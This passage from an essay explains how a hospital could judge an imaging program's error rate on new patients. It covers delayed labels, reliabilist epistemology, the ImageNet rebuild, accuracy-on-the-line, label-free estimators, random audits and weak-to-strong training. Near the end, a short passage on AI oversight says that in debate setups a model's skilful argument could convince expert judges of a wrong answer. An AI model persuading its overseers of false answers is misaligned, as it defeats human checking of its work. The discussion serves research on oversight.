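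Late labels are better than none, and Spelda and Stritecky say that delays increase regret only in the short run. That short run can be very long. Suppose diagnoses arrive d scans late. One way to cope is to run d + 1 separate copies of the method and give each scan to the next copy in turn, so that every copy has its last diagnosis before its next scan. Each copy sees only one scan in d + 1, and the bound becomes

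1.78 × √((d + 1) ln(m)/n).

If a hospital reads 50,000 scans a year and diagnoses take two years, d is 100,000. With ten programs, the bound still guarantees nothing after ten years, and takes about 5,800 years to shrink to five percentage points. In practice the forecast would probably do much better than the bound, because most populations change slowly. But a hospital that relies on this is again making an assumption about its patients.

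A hospital can do much more with a random sample of prompt labels. If it pays doctors to diagnose a random one in ten scans at once, and scores the programs only on those, it has about 10,000 labels after 100,000 scans. On average over the random choice, its regret over all 100,000 scans is then at most about 2.7 points. The same labels also give the error rate of each of the ten programs over that period to within 1.7 points, by Hoeffding's inequality with 95% confidence. So the hospital that can use meta-induction most easily can also measure the programs' error rates. Meta-induction adds a limit on its regret if the programs' ranking later changes, as long as it keeps paying for labels.

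## Arguments from how a predictor was built, tested and used

A hospital without labels can still learn from the vendor which scans the developers used to train its scan program, how they tested it, which other hospitals have bought it and what radiologists think of it. People often rely on this kind of information when they choose a surgeon or a car. Philosophers of computing have tried to work out when such information justifies believing a program's answers.

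### Process reliabilism

In 1979 the philosopher Alvin Goldman proposed that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, meaning one that tends to produce true beliefs. The believer need not understand the process or be able to show that it is reliable. *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough* (Smart, James and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of two bird-watchers, a novice and an expert, who both correctly believe they are looking at a pink-spotted flycatcher. The novice is guessing and the expert recognises the bird, so only the expert is justified, even though she can't fully explain how she recognised it. Smart and colleagues think that people who act on the outputs of machine learning have implicitly adopted Goldman's view.

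A process can be reliable in one place and not in another. Dragonflies find water by the way it polarizes light. Oil polarizes light much more strongly, so they also land in pools of oil and get stuck.

Suppose two hospitals buy the scan program on the same evidence, and it is wrong on 3% of scans at one and 30% at the other. According to process reliabilism, only doctors at the first hospital are justified in believing its answers, but nobody at either hospital can tell which error rate theirs has. Process reliabilism may be a good theory of justification, but it doesn't help a purchasing committee decide whether to buy the program.

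The theory also has to specify which process must be reliable. Using this program to read scans can have a different error rate from using it to read scans of men over 80, which is the reference-class problem again. The philosopher Stefan Buijsman, whose work Grote and colleagues discuss, suggests measuring reliability only over cases similar to the present one, within a range wide enough that a right answer is not an accident, but someone still has to decide which cases are similar.

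### Computational reliabilism

Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, adapt Goldman's theory to computer simulations. No person can follow every step of a large simulation, so nobody could justifiably believe its results if justification required following the steps. Durán and Formanek agree with Goldman that it doesn't, but they add that a researcher who considers a method reliable must be able to give reasons for thinking so. They describe four sources of such reasons: verification and validation, robustness analysis, a history of successful and unsuccessful use, and expert knowledge.

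Durán later extended computational reliabilism to machine learning. *Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) contrasts it with approaches that justify an output by showing how the algorithm's internal functions produced it. In computational reliabilism, the justification comes from outside the algorithm, so the theory can apply to a network that nobody understands.

Durán and Formanek consider verification and validation the stronger indicators of reliability and call expert knowledge by itself "rather weak". They don't say how to measure how much reliability each indicator adds, so a hospital has to work out for itself what the indicators imply about its predictor's error rate.

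### The four indicators at the new hospital

**Verification and validation.** Verification means checking that a program computes what its designers intended. The first Ariane 5 rocket failed about 37 seconds after launch because a 64-bit number in its guidance software was too large to convert to 16 bits. Engineers had reused the software from Ariane 4, where it had worked. Durán (2025), in *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms*, notes that formal verification would have caught the error. Similarly, a scanner at the new hospital might store brightness on a scale the program misreads. Engineers can look for this fault without any diagnoses, for example by sending the same scan through both hospitals' systems and comparing the answers. But verification cannot show that the program recognises a tumour, because nobody has written down exactly what a tumour looks like.

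Validation means comparing the program's answers with the world. Durán and Formanek quote an account by the engineers William Oberkampf and Timothy Trucano, in which validators measure a model's accuracy, extend the result to the conditions of intended use, and decide whether that accuracy is good enough. The vendor has measured accuracy at the test hospital, and the new hospital can decide what accuracy it needs. But the new hospital still needs a reason to extend the vendor's result to its own conditions.

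**Robustness analysis.** Scientists often check whether quite different models give the same result. In Durán and Formanek's example, researchers compared two simulations of an epidemic in Italy, one modelling individuals and the other modelling whole populations with travel between them. When such models agree, the result is less likely to come from one model's simplifications.

The new hospital can run two programs on its own unlabelled scans. If they give different yes-or-no answers on 20% of scans, exactly one of them is wrong on each of those scans. Their error rates therefore add up to at least 20%, so at least one program is wrong on 10% or more of all the scans. A similar test needs only one program. If a change in contrast too small to affect any diagnosis reverses 6% of the program's answers, the program must be wrong on at least 3% of either the original scans or the altered ones.

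Agreement does not give an upper limit on error, because two programs that agree on every scan can both be wrong. Durán and Formanek assume that the models are sufficiently varied, but programs trained on the same public scans may not be. Even the separately written programs that Knight and Leveson tested often failed on the same inputs.

The value of a program's history of use depends on what its earlier users recorded. Suppose 19 hospitals have accurately measured its error rate, and the highest figure is 7%. If a new hospital is exchangeable with those 19, there is at most a 1 in 20 chance that its rate is higher than all of theirs, so it can be 95% confident that its rate is no more than 7% without labelling any of its own scans. This is the argument behind conformal prediction, applied to hospitals instead of scans. It fails if the vendor left out bad results, or if the new hospital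 differs from the others in some relevant way, such as having much older scanners.

A history of satisfied customers is much weaker evidence, because hospitals may never discover the tumours that the program missed.

**Expert knowledge.** In 2016 Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a network to distinguish ID photos of about 730 people convicted of or wanted for crimes from about 1,120 photos of other people. It reached an AUC of 0.954. When they retrained it with randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, so the original network had apparently found some real pattern in the photos. Durán argues in *Machine learning, justification, and computational reliabilism* that Wu and Zhang were still not justified in believing that someone is a criminal because of their face. Their network had no connection to what anyone knows about crime from law, psychology or social science.

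Experts can raise this objection before anyone collects new photos. It is a good reason to doubt that the result would hold elsewhere, but it doesn't show how far accuracy would fall. Similarly, a radiologist who knows both makes of scanner may have good reason to think that tumours look the same on each, which supports applying the old error rate at the new hospital. A radiologist's general confidence in the program is weaker evidence, especially if it comes from reading about the original test.

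### Whether the indicators presuppose reliability

Grote and colleagues worry that computational reliabilism may presuppose what it is meant to provide. Expert opinion and a history of use are good guides in a field with sound standards for judging its tools. But machine learning often disrupts those standards. For example, people disagree about how much judges should rely on algorithmic risk scores.

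Suppose twenty hospitals adopt the scan program, each citing the earlier adopters and the radiologists who approve of it. A single test of 1,000 scans could be the only basis for the program's apparently long history of use and wide expert support.

Durán and Formanek require people to show that each indicator is itself reliable, and admit that they cannot say where this chain of justification ends. Durán adds that the indicators are provisional and the best that people can do with limited knowledge. This reply seems reasonable for some indicators. For example, a technician can check a scanner's brightness with an object of known density, whether or not the program is any good. It is much less convincing for a reputation that grew out of other people's reliance on the program.

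In *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, Schmidt and Blatt (2026) argue that a responsible assessment of reliability must rest on reasons the assessor actually has and take account of the system's users and the ethical stakes. This typically requires an institution that divides the work, since no single doctor can check the code, the scanners and the statistics. The institution could also find out whether twenty recommendations all come from one test.

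### Reliable enough to believe, but not to use

Smart and colleagues accept that a reliable program can justify a belief, but deny that reliability alone justifies using the program where people may be harmed. They discuss COMPAS, a program that scores how likely prisoners are to commit another crime. A prisoner cannot argue with the score or tell the program about extenuating circumstances, and the program cannot take responsibility for a mistake. They propose combining such programs with human procedures that let people challenge a decision and hold someone accountable for it.

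A reliabilist can accept all of this. Patients can't argue with a blood test either, but they can ask for another one, and a doctor remains responsible for the treatment. The disagreement is therefore mostly about what the hospital must provide besides a reliable program.

These procedures can also reveal errors, but some kinds more often than others. If the program classifies a patient as ill, doctors will probably order further tests, which can expose a false alarm. A patient wrongly classified as healthy has little reason to complain until symptoms appear. A hospital that estimated the program's error rate from complaints would therefore miss many of the errors that matter most.

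### Errors that no radiologist would make

The philosopher Paul Humphreys argued that a single outrageous error can be a reason to stop regarding an algorithm as reliable, even if it hardly changes the success rate. He imagined a man who identifies pictures of cubes almost perfectly but occasionally calls one a hippopotamus. Image classifiers make such errors. Scorzato (2024), in *Reliability and Interpretability in Science and Deep Learning*, describes pairs of images that people cannot tell apart, where a network classifies one correctly and misclassifies the other with more than 99% confidence.

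Errors on scans that look easy matter even if a program and a radiologist are equally accurate. Doctors know roughly which scans other doctors find difficult, so they can ask for a second opinion on those. If the program goes wrong on scans that look easy, nobody knows which scans need a second opinion.

A strange error can also be evidence about errors that nobody has seen yet. Suppose the hospital is 90% confident that its program recognises anatomy and makes a bizarre error once in a million scans. The other 10% is the probability that the program relies on some accidental feature and makes a bizarre error once in 10,000 scans. If one turns up in the first 1,000 scans, Bayes' theorem raises that probability from 10% to about 91%. The error changes the observed error rate by only a tenth of a percentage point, but it gives the hospital a strong reason to expect more bizarre errors. Humphreys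 was right that the kind of error matters, and a reliabilist can agree, because the kind of error is evidence about how reliable the process is.

Errors unlike human errors can be an advantage when a doctor also reads every scan. If the doctor and the program each miss 8% of ill patients, they both miss only about 0.6% of ill patients when their misses are unrelated, but 8% when they overlook the same tumours. Errors unlike human errors are therefore most dangerous when the program works alone.

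Durán accepts that Humphreys raised a compelling problem, and replies by separating random errors from systematic ones. If an error does not recur when the algorithm is rerun under similar conditions, it may have been bad luck, and people can keep their opinion of the algorithm. This reply doesn't help much with the scan program. A fixed program normally gives the same answer to the same scan, so nearly all its errors will count as systematic.

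To explain a systematic error, Durán looks for an indicator that was inadequate, incorrect or missing. A face-recognition system tested on uncovered faces may fail when people start wearing masks, so the original validation becomes inadequate. Wu and Zhang used an incorrect indicator when they relied on predictive accuracy where they needed a connection to knowledge about crime. An indicator was missing for the program NarxCare, which wrongly flagged a patient as a drug user because it counted her pets' prescriptions as hers, a possibility nobody had considered when assessing it. The hospital can use this method to investigate an error only after discovering it.

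### Neither an instrument nor an expert

Duede argues that the hospital cannot justify trusting a deep learning program in the way it justifies trusting a thermometer or a consultant.

A mercury thermometer works because mercury expands when heated, by the same amount in every hospital. People can rely on such an instrument without knowing the theory behind it. Galileo, for example, kept improving his telescopes when nobody could properly explain how lenses refract light. Other scientific tools, such as computer simulations, carry out mathematical procedures, and scientists know the principles behind them and when they apply. No fixed physical process connects a tumour to the scan program's answer "diseased", and nobody knows what general principles the program's weights implement.

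Experts can give reasons that others can evaluate. A physicist who can't follow a proof may still accept the theorem, because other mathematicians have checked the proof. Even if the scan program has reasons for its answers, nobody can examine them in this way.

Duede thinks scientists can be justified in relying on deep learning, but with a new kind of justification, which may come from experiments on the networks themselves.

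Duede's argument is weakest where people can count errors. The hospital could use a random sample of labelled local scans to calculate an interval for the program's error rate, whether the program resembles a thermometer, a consultant or neither. Duede objects to relying on a track record alone because of extreme cases and underspecification. These objections are most serious when the population has changed and no new labels are available. Physical theory gives the new hospital a reason to trust a thermometer tested elsewhere, but nobody has a comparable theory for the scan program.

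### Knowing the mechanism

If a hospital can't count a program's errors, it could try to find out how the program reaches its answers. In 2016, Marco Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME, a tool that approximates a classifier's behaviour near one input with a simpler model, to show that a classifier was using snow in the background to tell wolves from huskies. But Grote and colleagues point out that such tools can be wrong, disagree with each other and be fooled by deliberate attacks. Duede adds that they show how a model responds to particular inputs but don't reveal any general rule. These tools can give a good reason to distrust a program, such as its reliance on snow in one photo, but a much weaker reason to trust it on the next photo, even if it relied on fur in the previous ten.

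Some philosophers think a model's reliance on the wrong features undermines knowledge even when its answers are right. Vandenburgh argues in *Machine Learning and Knowledge* (2023) that luck is built into how such a model produces its answers, so it provides statistical evidence rather than knowledge. Background statistics alone can sometimes make a model reliable, as with the rule that classifies everyone at the new hospital as healthy.

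*Beyond Accuracy* uses a similar idea to measure a model's justification deficit, the degree to which its confident predictions depend on causally irrelevant features. In experiments on two benchmarks with known causal structure, high accuracy did not guarantee a low deficit. A high deficit could be a useful warning that a model may do badly after a shift, but to measure it, a hospital would first have to know which features of a scan are causally relevant.

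Understanding a model can also reveal problems that testing would miss. In 2015, Rich Caruana and colleagues described a model that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low-risk. The prediction was statistically accurate, and more records from the same hospital would only have confirmed it. But Durán notes that doctors had assumed the model compared patients who received the same care. If asthmatic patients did well because doctors treated them more intensively, sending them home based on a low risk score could kill them.

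Scorzato makes a more general case for simple models. He argues that people need to know a model's assumptions, but they don't need to follow every step of its calculation, which nobody can do for a large physics simulation either. A few equations determine the simulation's results, and scientists know that details such as the starting value of the random-number generator don't matter. For a deep network, nobody can say which details of the training data or initial weights matter, so a full list of assumptions could include billions of numbers. Scientists also usually state where a traditional model applies in terms of measurable quantities, so users can recognise a case that falls outside that range.

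Scorzato argues that scientists estimate how wrong a model could be by comparing it with a class of reasonable alternatives, and that this class is very hard to define for deep networks. He therefore considers interpretability, in the sense of having simple assumptions, a precondition for a plausible assessment of reliability. He concedes that complexity alone is no reason to reject deep networks, because often no simpler model does the same job.

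A reliabilist can reply that a simple model may still be wrong. A hospital could fully understand a rule that detects tumours by brightness and still not know how many tumours the rule misses without counting them.

Once one hospital has counted a predictor's errors, though, knowing how the predictor works can help another hospital estimate its own error rate. Suppose a rule calls a scan diseased if its brightest spot is above 46. At the first hospital, the brightest spots on scans of ill patients follow a bell curve with an average of 60 and a standard deviation of 10, so the rule misses 8% of ill patients. A technician scans the same object at both hospitals and finds that the second hospital's scanner reads 5 units darker. If the patients are otherwise alike, the average there is 55, and the second hospital can work out without labelling any scans that the rule will miss about 18% of its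 ill patients.

A reliabilist could do something similar with a network that nobody understands. The developers could darken the 1,000 labelled test scans by 5 units, run the network again and count its errors. But a network might respond to the shape of the scanner's table or a mark in the corner of the image, while only the brightest spot can affect the simple rule. Nobody can imitate every difference between two hospitals. Scorzato's strongest point is therefore that simple assumptions let people work out which differences they have to check.

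### Which indicators are evidence about the error rate

One way to sort these grounds is to ask, following Mayo and Cox's principle, whether a high error rate would probably have led to a different finding.

| Ground for relying on the program | Evidence about the local error rate | Help in finding or repairing errors |
|---|---|---|
| Verified code and file formats | Rules out particular faults only | Finds those faults before use |
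| Disagreement between programs | Sets a lower limit | Picks out scans for a doctor to read |
| Agreement between programs | Weak, unless they fail independently | Little |
| Error rates measured at other hospitals | Sets an upper limit if the hospitals are exchangeable | Shows which sites to investigate |
| Use without measured errors | Very weak | Some errors come to light through complaints |
| Knowledge of scanners and disease | Helps to judge whether an earlier count still applies | Suggests what to test |
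| Explanations of single answers | Can reveal a reason for distrust | Can expose reliance on the wrong features |
| Simple, known assumptions | Can help to adjust an earlier count | Makes faults easier to locate |
| Procedures for challenging decisions | None until someone checks the answers | Finds false alarms more easily than missed illness |

None of these grounds puts a useful upper limit on the new hospital's error rate unless somebody, somewhere, has counted errors on labelled scans.

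## Experiments on new data and on answers that are hard to mark

The developers counted the scan program's errors at the test hospital, and the new hospital wants to know whether the count still applies to its own scans. Most of the large experiments on this question have used photographs, because almost anyone can label a photo in a few seconds.

### Rebuilding a famous test

ImageNet is a collection of photos, many of them from the website Flickr, sorted into 1,000 classes such as dog breeds and kitchen tools. For almost a decade, researchers compared image classifiers by their accuracy on the same 50,000 ImageNet photos. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tested the classifiers on new photos collected in the same way. They took candidates uploaded to Flickr in a similar period and showed them in grids of 48 to paid online workers,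 who picked out the photos that belonged to a given class. At least ten workers saw each photo. The grids also contained photos from the old test, so the researchers could see how often workers picked those and choose ten new photos per class with a similar spread of selection rates. They then removed wrong labels by hand. They also rebuilt the test for CIFAR-10, a set of tiny images in ten classes, in much the same way.

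All the classifiers were less accurate on the new photos, by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10. The best ImageNet classifier's accuracy fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, so its error rate rose from about 17% to 28%. With 10,000 photos in the new ImageNet test, chance can explain a difference of only about one point.

The results count against an obvious explanation for the lost accuracy, that researchers had overused the old test by spending years adjusting classifiers to do well on it. If so, the newest classifiers should have lost the most, since they came after the most adjustment, but they generally lost the least. Each point of accuracy gained on the old CIFAR-10 test came with a gain of about 1.7 points on the new one, and on ImageNet about 1.1. The ranking of the classifiers hardly changed. Recht and colleagues admit that their comparison would not reveal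 overuse that had affected every classifier about equally.

The choice of photos mattered much more. Recht and colleagues made three ImageNet tests from the same Flickr candidates, all with correct labels. Compared with the old test, accuracy was about 12 points lower on photos that workers had picked 73% of the time on average, 3 points lower on photos picked 85% of the time, and 2 points higher on photos picked 93% of the time. Choosing photos with a different pick rate, a detail that most descriptions of a test would leave out, can therefore change accuracy by 14 points.

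In 2020 Logan Engstrom and colleagues traced much of the drop to the way the test was rebuilt. Ten workers give only a rough estimate of how recognisable a photo is. When many of the candidates are poor, a photo that eight out of ten workers picked would often have been picked by a smaller share of a larger group. The new test therefore contained harder photos than intended. After correcting for this, they estimated that about 3.6 points of an 11.7-point drop remained unexplained.

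Even careful researchers who tried to create two identical populations failed. Two hospitals that both treat "adults referred for a chest scan" have not tried to match their patients, so their populations probably differ too.

### Accuracy on a line

Recht and colleagues suggest a simple model of why the ranking survived. Each classifier has a skill s, and the difficulty of the photos in a test follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The classifier's accuracy is then

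accuracy = Φ( (s − μ) / √(σ² + 1) ),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If two tests have the same σ, switching from one to the other subtracts the same amount from every classifier's z. The ImageNet figures roughly fit this. The best classifier's z fell by 0.36, and that of AlexNet, a much older network whose accuracy fell from 56.5% to 44.0%, fell by 0.31. A drop of 0.34 takes a classifier from 50% to 37%, but from 95% only to 90%, so better classifiers lose fewer points. Recht and colleagues do not offer this as the true explanation.

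Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, looked for the same pattern in other data. They tested more than 3,000 models, from nearest neighbours and random forests to modern networks, on cases like their training data and on cases from a different population. They then plotted each model's accuracy on the second set against its accuracy on the first, using the z scale. R² is the share of the variation in accuracy on the different population that a straight line accounts for.

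| Trained on | Tested on | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | A rebuilt CIFAR-10 test | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| ImageNet | The rebuilt ImageNet test | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images from 2002–2013 | Images from 2016–2018, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife photos, after earlier training on ImageNet | Photos from other cameras | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wildlife photos only | Photos from other cameras | 63 | 0.536 |

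On CIFAR-10, changing a model's size, its training time or the amount of training data moved it along the line relating old accuracy to new accuracy, but not off it. A buyer who expects such a line should choose the program with the best old accuracy. To predict that program's new accuracy, the buyer also needs to know where the line lies. Finding that out takes labelled cases from the new population, and a hospital with enough of those could test the program on them directly.

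### When the line breaks

Test accuracy was least informative in the experiment most like the new hospital's situation. Miller and colleagues trained models to recognise tumour tissue on slides from several hospitals, then tested them on slides from another hospital, which stained and photographed its samples differently. Models that were right on 95% of slides from the original hospitals were right on between about 50% and 95% of the new ones, where guessing would be right on 50%. The spread remained when the researchers averaged each model's results over ten training runs. Training on heavily altered copies of the images reduced the spread but did not remove it.

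The ranking of two programs can reverse on new data. Suppose half the patients in a test are ill, and technicians mark the scans of 98% of the ill patients and 2% of the healthy ones. A program that relies only on the mark is right 98% of the time, and one that relies on the tumour is right 92% of the time. At a hospital that doesn't mark scans, the first program labels every patient healthy, while the second still works.

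Mistakes in the training labels can have a similar effect. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) found that when labels are noisy and many features are irrelevant, models that are more accurate on familiar data can be less accurate on new data. To reproduce a wrong label, a model has to use some irrelevant detail of the case, which may do little harm until such details change.

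*DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) studies data pooled from several sources, where the share of each label differs between sources and later changes. A model trained on such data can learn to recognise the source instead of the condition. The paper measures each model's accuracy on the group it served worst. Over five training runs, this accuracy on familiar data did not reliably predict the same accuracy after the change, but the size of the change predicted it well. A hospital would need diagnoses to measure that change.

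The line still appears in recent work. In *CNS-Bench* (2025), which alters images in gradual steps, accuracy on the altered images correlates with accuracy on the originals. The larger networks in one family did better on altered images, but their higher accuracy on the originals explained this. The line seems to hold when new cases are harder for every model in much the same way. It seems to fail when some models rely on features that no longer predict the answer, and a hospital usually doesn't know which kind of change it faces.

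### Estimating accuracy from confidence

The new hospital has thousands of scans without diagnoses, and there are several methods for estimating a program's error rate from these. The simplest subtracts the program's average confidence, the probability it gives to its own answers, from 100%, so an average confidence of 93% gives an estimated error rate of 7%. This estimate is often too low because networks are often overconfident, especially when the new data differ from their training data.

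Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, use a threshold instead. For the scan program, their method works like this:

1. The developers run the program on the 1,000 labelled scans from the test hospital, where it makes 50 errors.
2. They find the confidence level that exactly 50 of the 1,000 scans fall below. Say it is 70%. These need not be the 50 scans the program got wrong.
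3. The new hospital runs the program on 10,000 unlabelled scans and counts how many fall below 70%.
4. If 900 do, the estimated error rate is 9%.

Across their image and text data, Garg and colleagues found these estimates two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. The method assumes that the share of scans below the threshold still matches the share of errors. The program that relied on marks could break this assumption by labeling every unmarked scan healthy with high confidence.

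### Estimating accuracy from agreement

Christina Baek and colleagues use several models together. They noticed that when the accuracies of many networks lie on a line, the rates at which pairs of these networks agree with each other also lie on a line, with nearly the same slope and position. Measuring agreement takes no labels. The method in *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) therefore has these steps, shown here with invented figures and plain percentages instead of the z scale:

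1. Train several networks on the same labelled data.
2. For each pair, measure how often the two give the same answer on old cases and on new ones. Suppose one pair agrees on 96% of old cases and 90% of new ones, another on 92% and 84%, and a third on 88% and 78%.
3. Fit a line. Here, new agreement = 1.5 × old agreement − 54.
4. Put the program's old accuracy into the same formula. An accuracy of 95% gives 88.5%, so the estimated error rate is 11.5%.

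On familiar data, two networks that differ only in their random starting points often disagree about as frequently as each one errs, which gives some reason to expect agreement to track accuracy. But if all the networks rely on marks, they will agree almost perfectly at a hospital without marks and be wrong about the same patients. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) notes that neither the accuracy line nor the agreement line holds under every kind of shift.

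Copies of a large pretrained model that have each had a little extra training may be too similar for their agreement to mean much. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) found that the line appeared reliably, in both images and language, when each copy started with a different random final layer, but not when only the order or selection of the training data changed.

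### How well the estimates do

In *ODP-Bench*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) compared ten label-free methods on 29 sets of new data, using 1,444 models. They used rank correlation to measure how well each method ordered the models by accuracy. A correlation of 1 means the order was exactly right, 0 means it was unrelated to the true order, and −1 means it was reversed.

| New data | Confidence threshold | Agreement |
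|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 images with artificial damage | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Rebuilt ImageNet test | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Online comments, worded by or about other groups | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Product reviews by other people | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| Wildlife photos from other cameras | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Tissue slides from another hospital | 0.30 | −0.64 |
| Chest X-rays of ill women | 0.05 | −0.53 |

Both methods work almost perfectly on artificially damaged images and on the rebuilt ImageNet test, but fail on the medical data. On the tissue slides, the agreement method tended to rate the worse models higher. Two of the other eight methods ranked the models fairly well on the slides, and one of those two also ranked them fairly well on the X-rays. But a hospital would need labels to find out which method suits its own scans.

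Yu and colleagues suspect that overconfidence about certain groups causes some of these failures. In a set of celebrity portraits, most blond people are women, so models confidently classify blond men as not blond. The methods worked when the researchers tested them on separate classes of objects, without such a misleading association.

The hospital could not learn its error rate even from a perfect ranking, because a method that always estimated a tenth of the true error rate would still have a rank correlation of 1.

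### Why no estimate works for every shift

These failures are partly unavoidable. Garg and colleagues prove that no method can estimate the accuracy of every possible classifier from unlabelled new cases without assumptions about the shift that determine how likely each label is for each new case. This is true even with complete knowledge of the old population and unlimited unlabelled cases from the new one.

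To see why, suppose two scan programs disagree on only one kind of scan. The difference between their accuracies at the new hospital depends only on how common that kind of scan is and how often those patients are ill. A method that could estimate every program's accuracy would therefore also give the probability of illness for every kind of scan. The hospital could use those probabilities to diagnose its patients as accurately as the best possible program would, so estimating accuracy in general is as hard as finding that program.

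*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) lists the usual assumptions about how data change. Under label shift, the share of ill patients changes, but the scans of ill patients and of healthy patients each look as they did before. Under covariate shift, the mix of scans changes, but a patient with a given scan is as likely to be ill as before. Under concept shift, that likelihood changes.

The choice of assumption can matter a great deal. At the test hospital, half the patients were ill, and the program missed 8% of them and flagged 2% of the healthy ones. Suppose it flags 290 of 10,000 patients at the new hospital. If the program's answer is all anyone knows about each scan, two explanations fit this result equally well.

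| | Label shift | Covariate shift |
|---|---|---|
| Ill patients | 100 | 1,017 |
| Ill patients whom the program misses | 8 | 733 |
| False alarms | 198 | 6 |
| Error rate | 2.1% | 7.4% |

Under the second explanation, the error rate is more than three times as high and the program misses about 90 times as many ill patients. More unlabelled scans would not help decide between the two explanations. A hospital that knows it serves a healthier population has a reason to prefer the first.

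Somewhat weaker assumptions can still give an upper limit on the error rate. Suppose covariate shift holds and no kind of scan is more than three times as common at the new hospital as at the old one. The error rate is then at most 15%, three times the old 5%, because at worst all the errors are on scans that have become three times as common. If some kinds have increased by more than that, the hospital can send enough of those scans to a doctor to bring the rest within the limit. But this requires knowing how common each kind of scan is at both hospitals, which is very hard to estimate for images. If a new machine produces scans unlike any at the test hospital, a doctor has to read all of them.

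*ODD* (2025) improves on another way to calculate a limit, which Elan Rosenfeld and Saurabh Garg proposed in 2023. Developers train a second model, the critic, to agree with the program on old scans and disagree with it as often as possible on new ones. If the critic disagrees on 1% of old scans and 20% of new ones, the limit on the new error rate is 5% plus the 19-point increase, or 24%. The limit is valid if the program's disagreement with the true diagnoses increases by no more than its disagreement with the critic. This seems plausible for many shifts because the critic is trained to disagree so often on new scans, but nobody can confirm it without labels.

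A few diagnoses help far more than any of these methods. In the example above, about one in 1,200 of the patients the program passes is ill under label shift, and about one in 13 under covariate shift. If the hospital learns the diagnoses of 100 randomly chosen patients the program passed, the chance that none of them is ill is only about four in 10,000 under covariate shift.

### Checking a random sample of answers

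The same idea works for any stream of answers. After a program has answered, its users check a random sample of the answers. If 300 such checks turn up no error, then by the rule of three the error rate is below about 1%, with 95% confidence. This holds wherever the training data came from, because the random choice alone makes the checked answers representative of the rest. Training data that resemble the real cases still help to make the program accurate.

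The limit holds only for the population that the users sampled from, and it depends on what share of errors the checkers notice. If they notice only half of all errors, 300 clean checks support a limit of 2%, and if they notice one in ten, the limit is 10%. The checks put no limit on any kind of error that the checkers never notice.

Some answers are hard for people to mark, such as a long argument about whether a drug is safe. AI safety researchers have discussed letting a model give reasons for its answer, or letting two models argue about it in front of a human judge. An expert who would need a month to answer a question alone might judge the reasons in a day. But this check assumes that experts are convinced only by right answers, and a skilful argument could convince them of a wrong one.

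Random checks also give little protection against rare disasters. If a system produces one disastrous answer in 10,000 and people check one answer in 100, they will miss 99% of the disasters. They learn how well the system does on average, which is useful when errors do moderate harm and people can correct them later.

### Learning from a weaker supervisor

If even experts cannot mark answers reliably, a developer could train a model on their imperfect labels and hope that it does better than they do. In 2023 Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI tested this idea in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, with a small model in place of the human experts:

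1. They trained a small model, about as capable as GPT-2, on correct labels for a task.
2. The small model labelled new examples, making many mistakes.
3. They trained GPT-4, a much stronger model at the time, on the small model's labels.
4. They compared GPT-4 with the small model, and with a copy of GPT-4 that they had trained on correct labels.

The experiments measured how much of the gap between the small model and GPT-4 trained on correct answers remained closed when GPT-4 learned from the small model instead. For example, if the small model scores 60%, and GPT-4 scores 90% when trained on correct answers and 75% when trained on the small model's answers, the weaker training has closed half the gap. On language tasks, it typically closed about half, and nearly 80% when the training also rewarded GPT-4 for confidence in its own answers where these differed from the small model's. On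 predicting which chatbot replies people prefer, it closed only about 10%.

GPT-4 could outperform its supervisor because it had already learned a lot about language before this training, and the weak labels mostly showed it which task to do. This is encouraging, but the experimenters could calculate the gap only because they had the correct labels. Someone without correct labels can't tell whether a new task is more like the 80% case or the 10% case.

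Moses Charikar and colleagues proved in 2024 that in some settings, a strong model's disagreement with its supervisor reveals how much it has improved. Measure errors by average squared distance, and suppose that the truth is among the functions the strong model can learn and that any average of two such functions is another. If training finds the function closest to the weak labels, then

strong model's error ≤ weak supervisor's error − distance between the two.

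If the supervisor's error is 0.20 and the average squared distance between its answers and the strong model's is 0.08, the strong model's error is at most 0.12. Anyone can measure the distance without correct labels, but the supervisor's error is still unknown, and so is whether the strong model can learn the true function.

The improvement also depends on the two models making different mistakes. Shashwat Goel and colleagues reported in 2025 that as language models become more capable, their mistakes become more alike. This makes it less reliable to have one model mark another's answers, because the marker will tend to accept errors it would have made itself.

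### When the answer key is wrong

The experiments so far treat somebody's labels as the truth, which becomes less safe as models improve. Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *TheoPhysEval*, asked physicists for 50 unpublished research problems that a world expert could typically solve in about a day or less. Each answer was a hard-to-guess number or series of numbers that a computer could mark. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which could search the web and write its own programs, solved 49 of the 50.

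The model's score was lower at first because the researchers marked several more of its answers as wrong. When they went back to the experts who had set the problems, they found subtle errors in the experts' solutions. After the experts corrected these, the model's answer was right in every such case. The one remaining failure was a problem that none of the five systems in the study solved, and its solution involves a play on the wording of the question.

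This should happen more often with better models. Suppose an answer key is wrong on 10% of problems and a model on 2%, that their errors are independent, and that their wrong answers never match. The model and the key then disagree on 11.8% of problems, and only the key is wrong in about five out of six of those disagreements. If the model is instead wrong on half the problems, only the key is wrong in fewer than one disagreement in ten. A disagreement is therefore stronger evidence of an error in the key when the model is more accurate.

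Researchers tend to recheck surprising failures, but have less reason to recheck answers that match the answer key. If a model and an expert make the same mistake, the answer is marked correct and nobody investigates. Shared mistakes are unlikely when the two work out a long number separately, and much more likely when they make a yes-or-no diagnosis.

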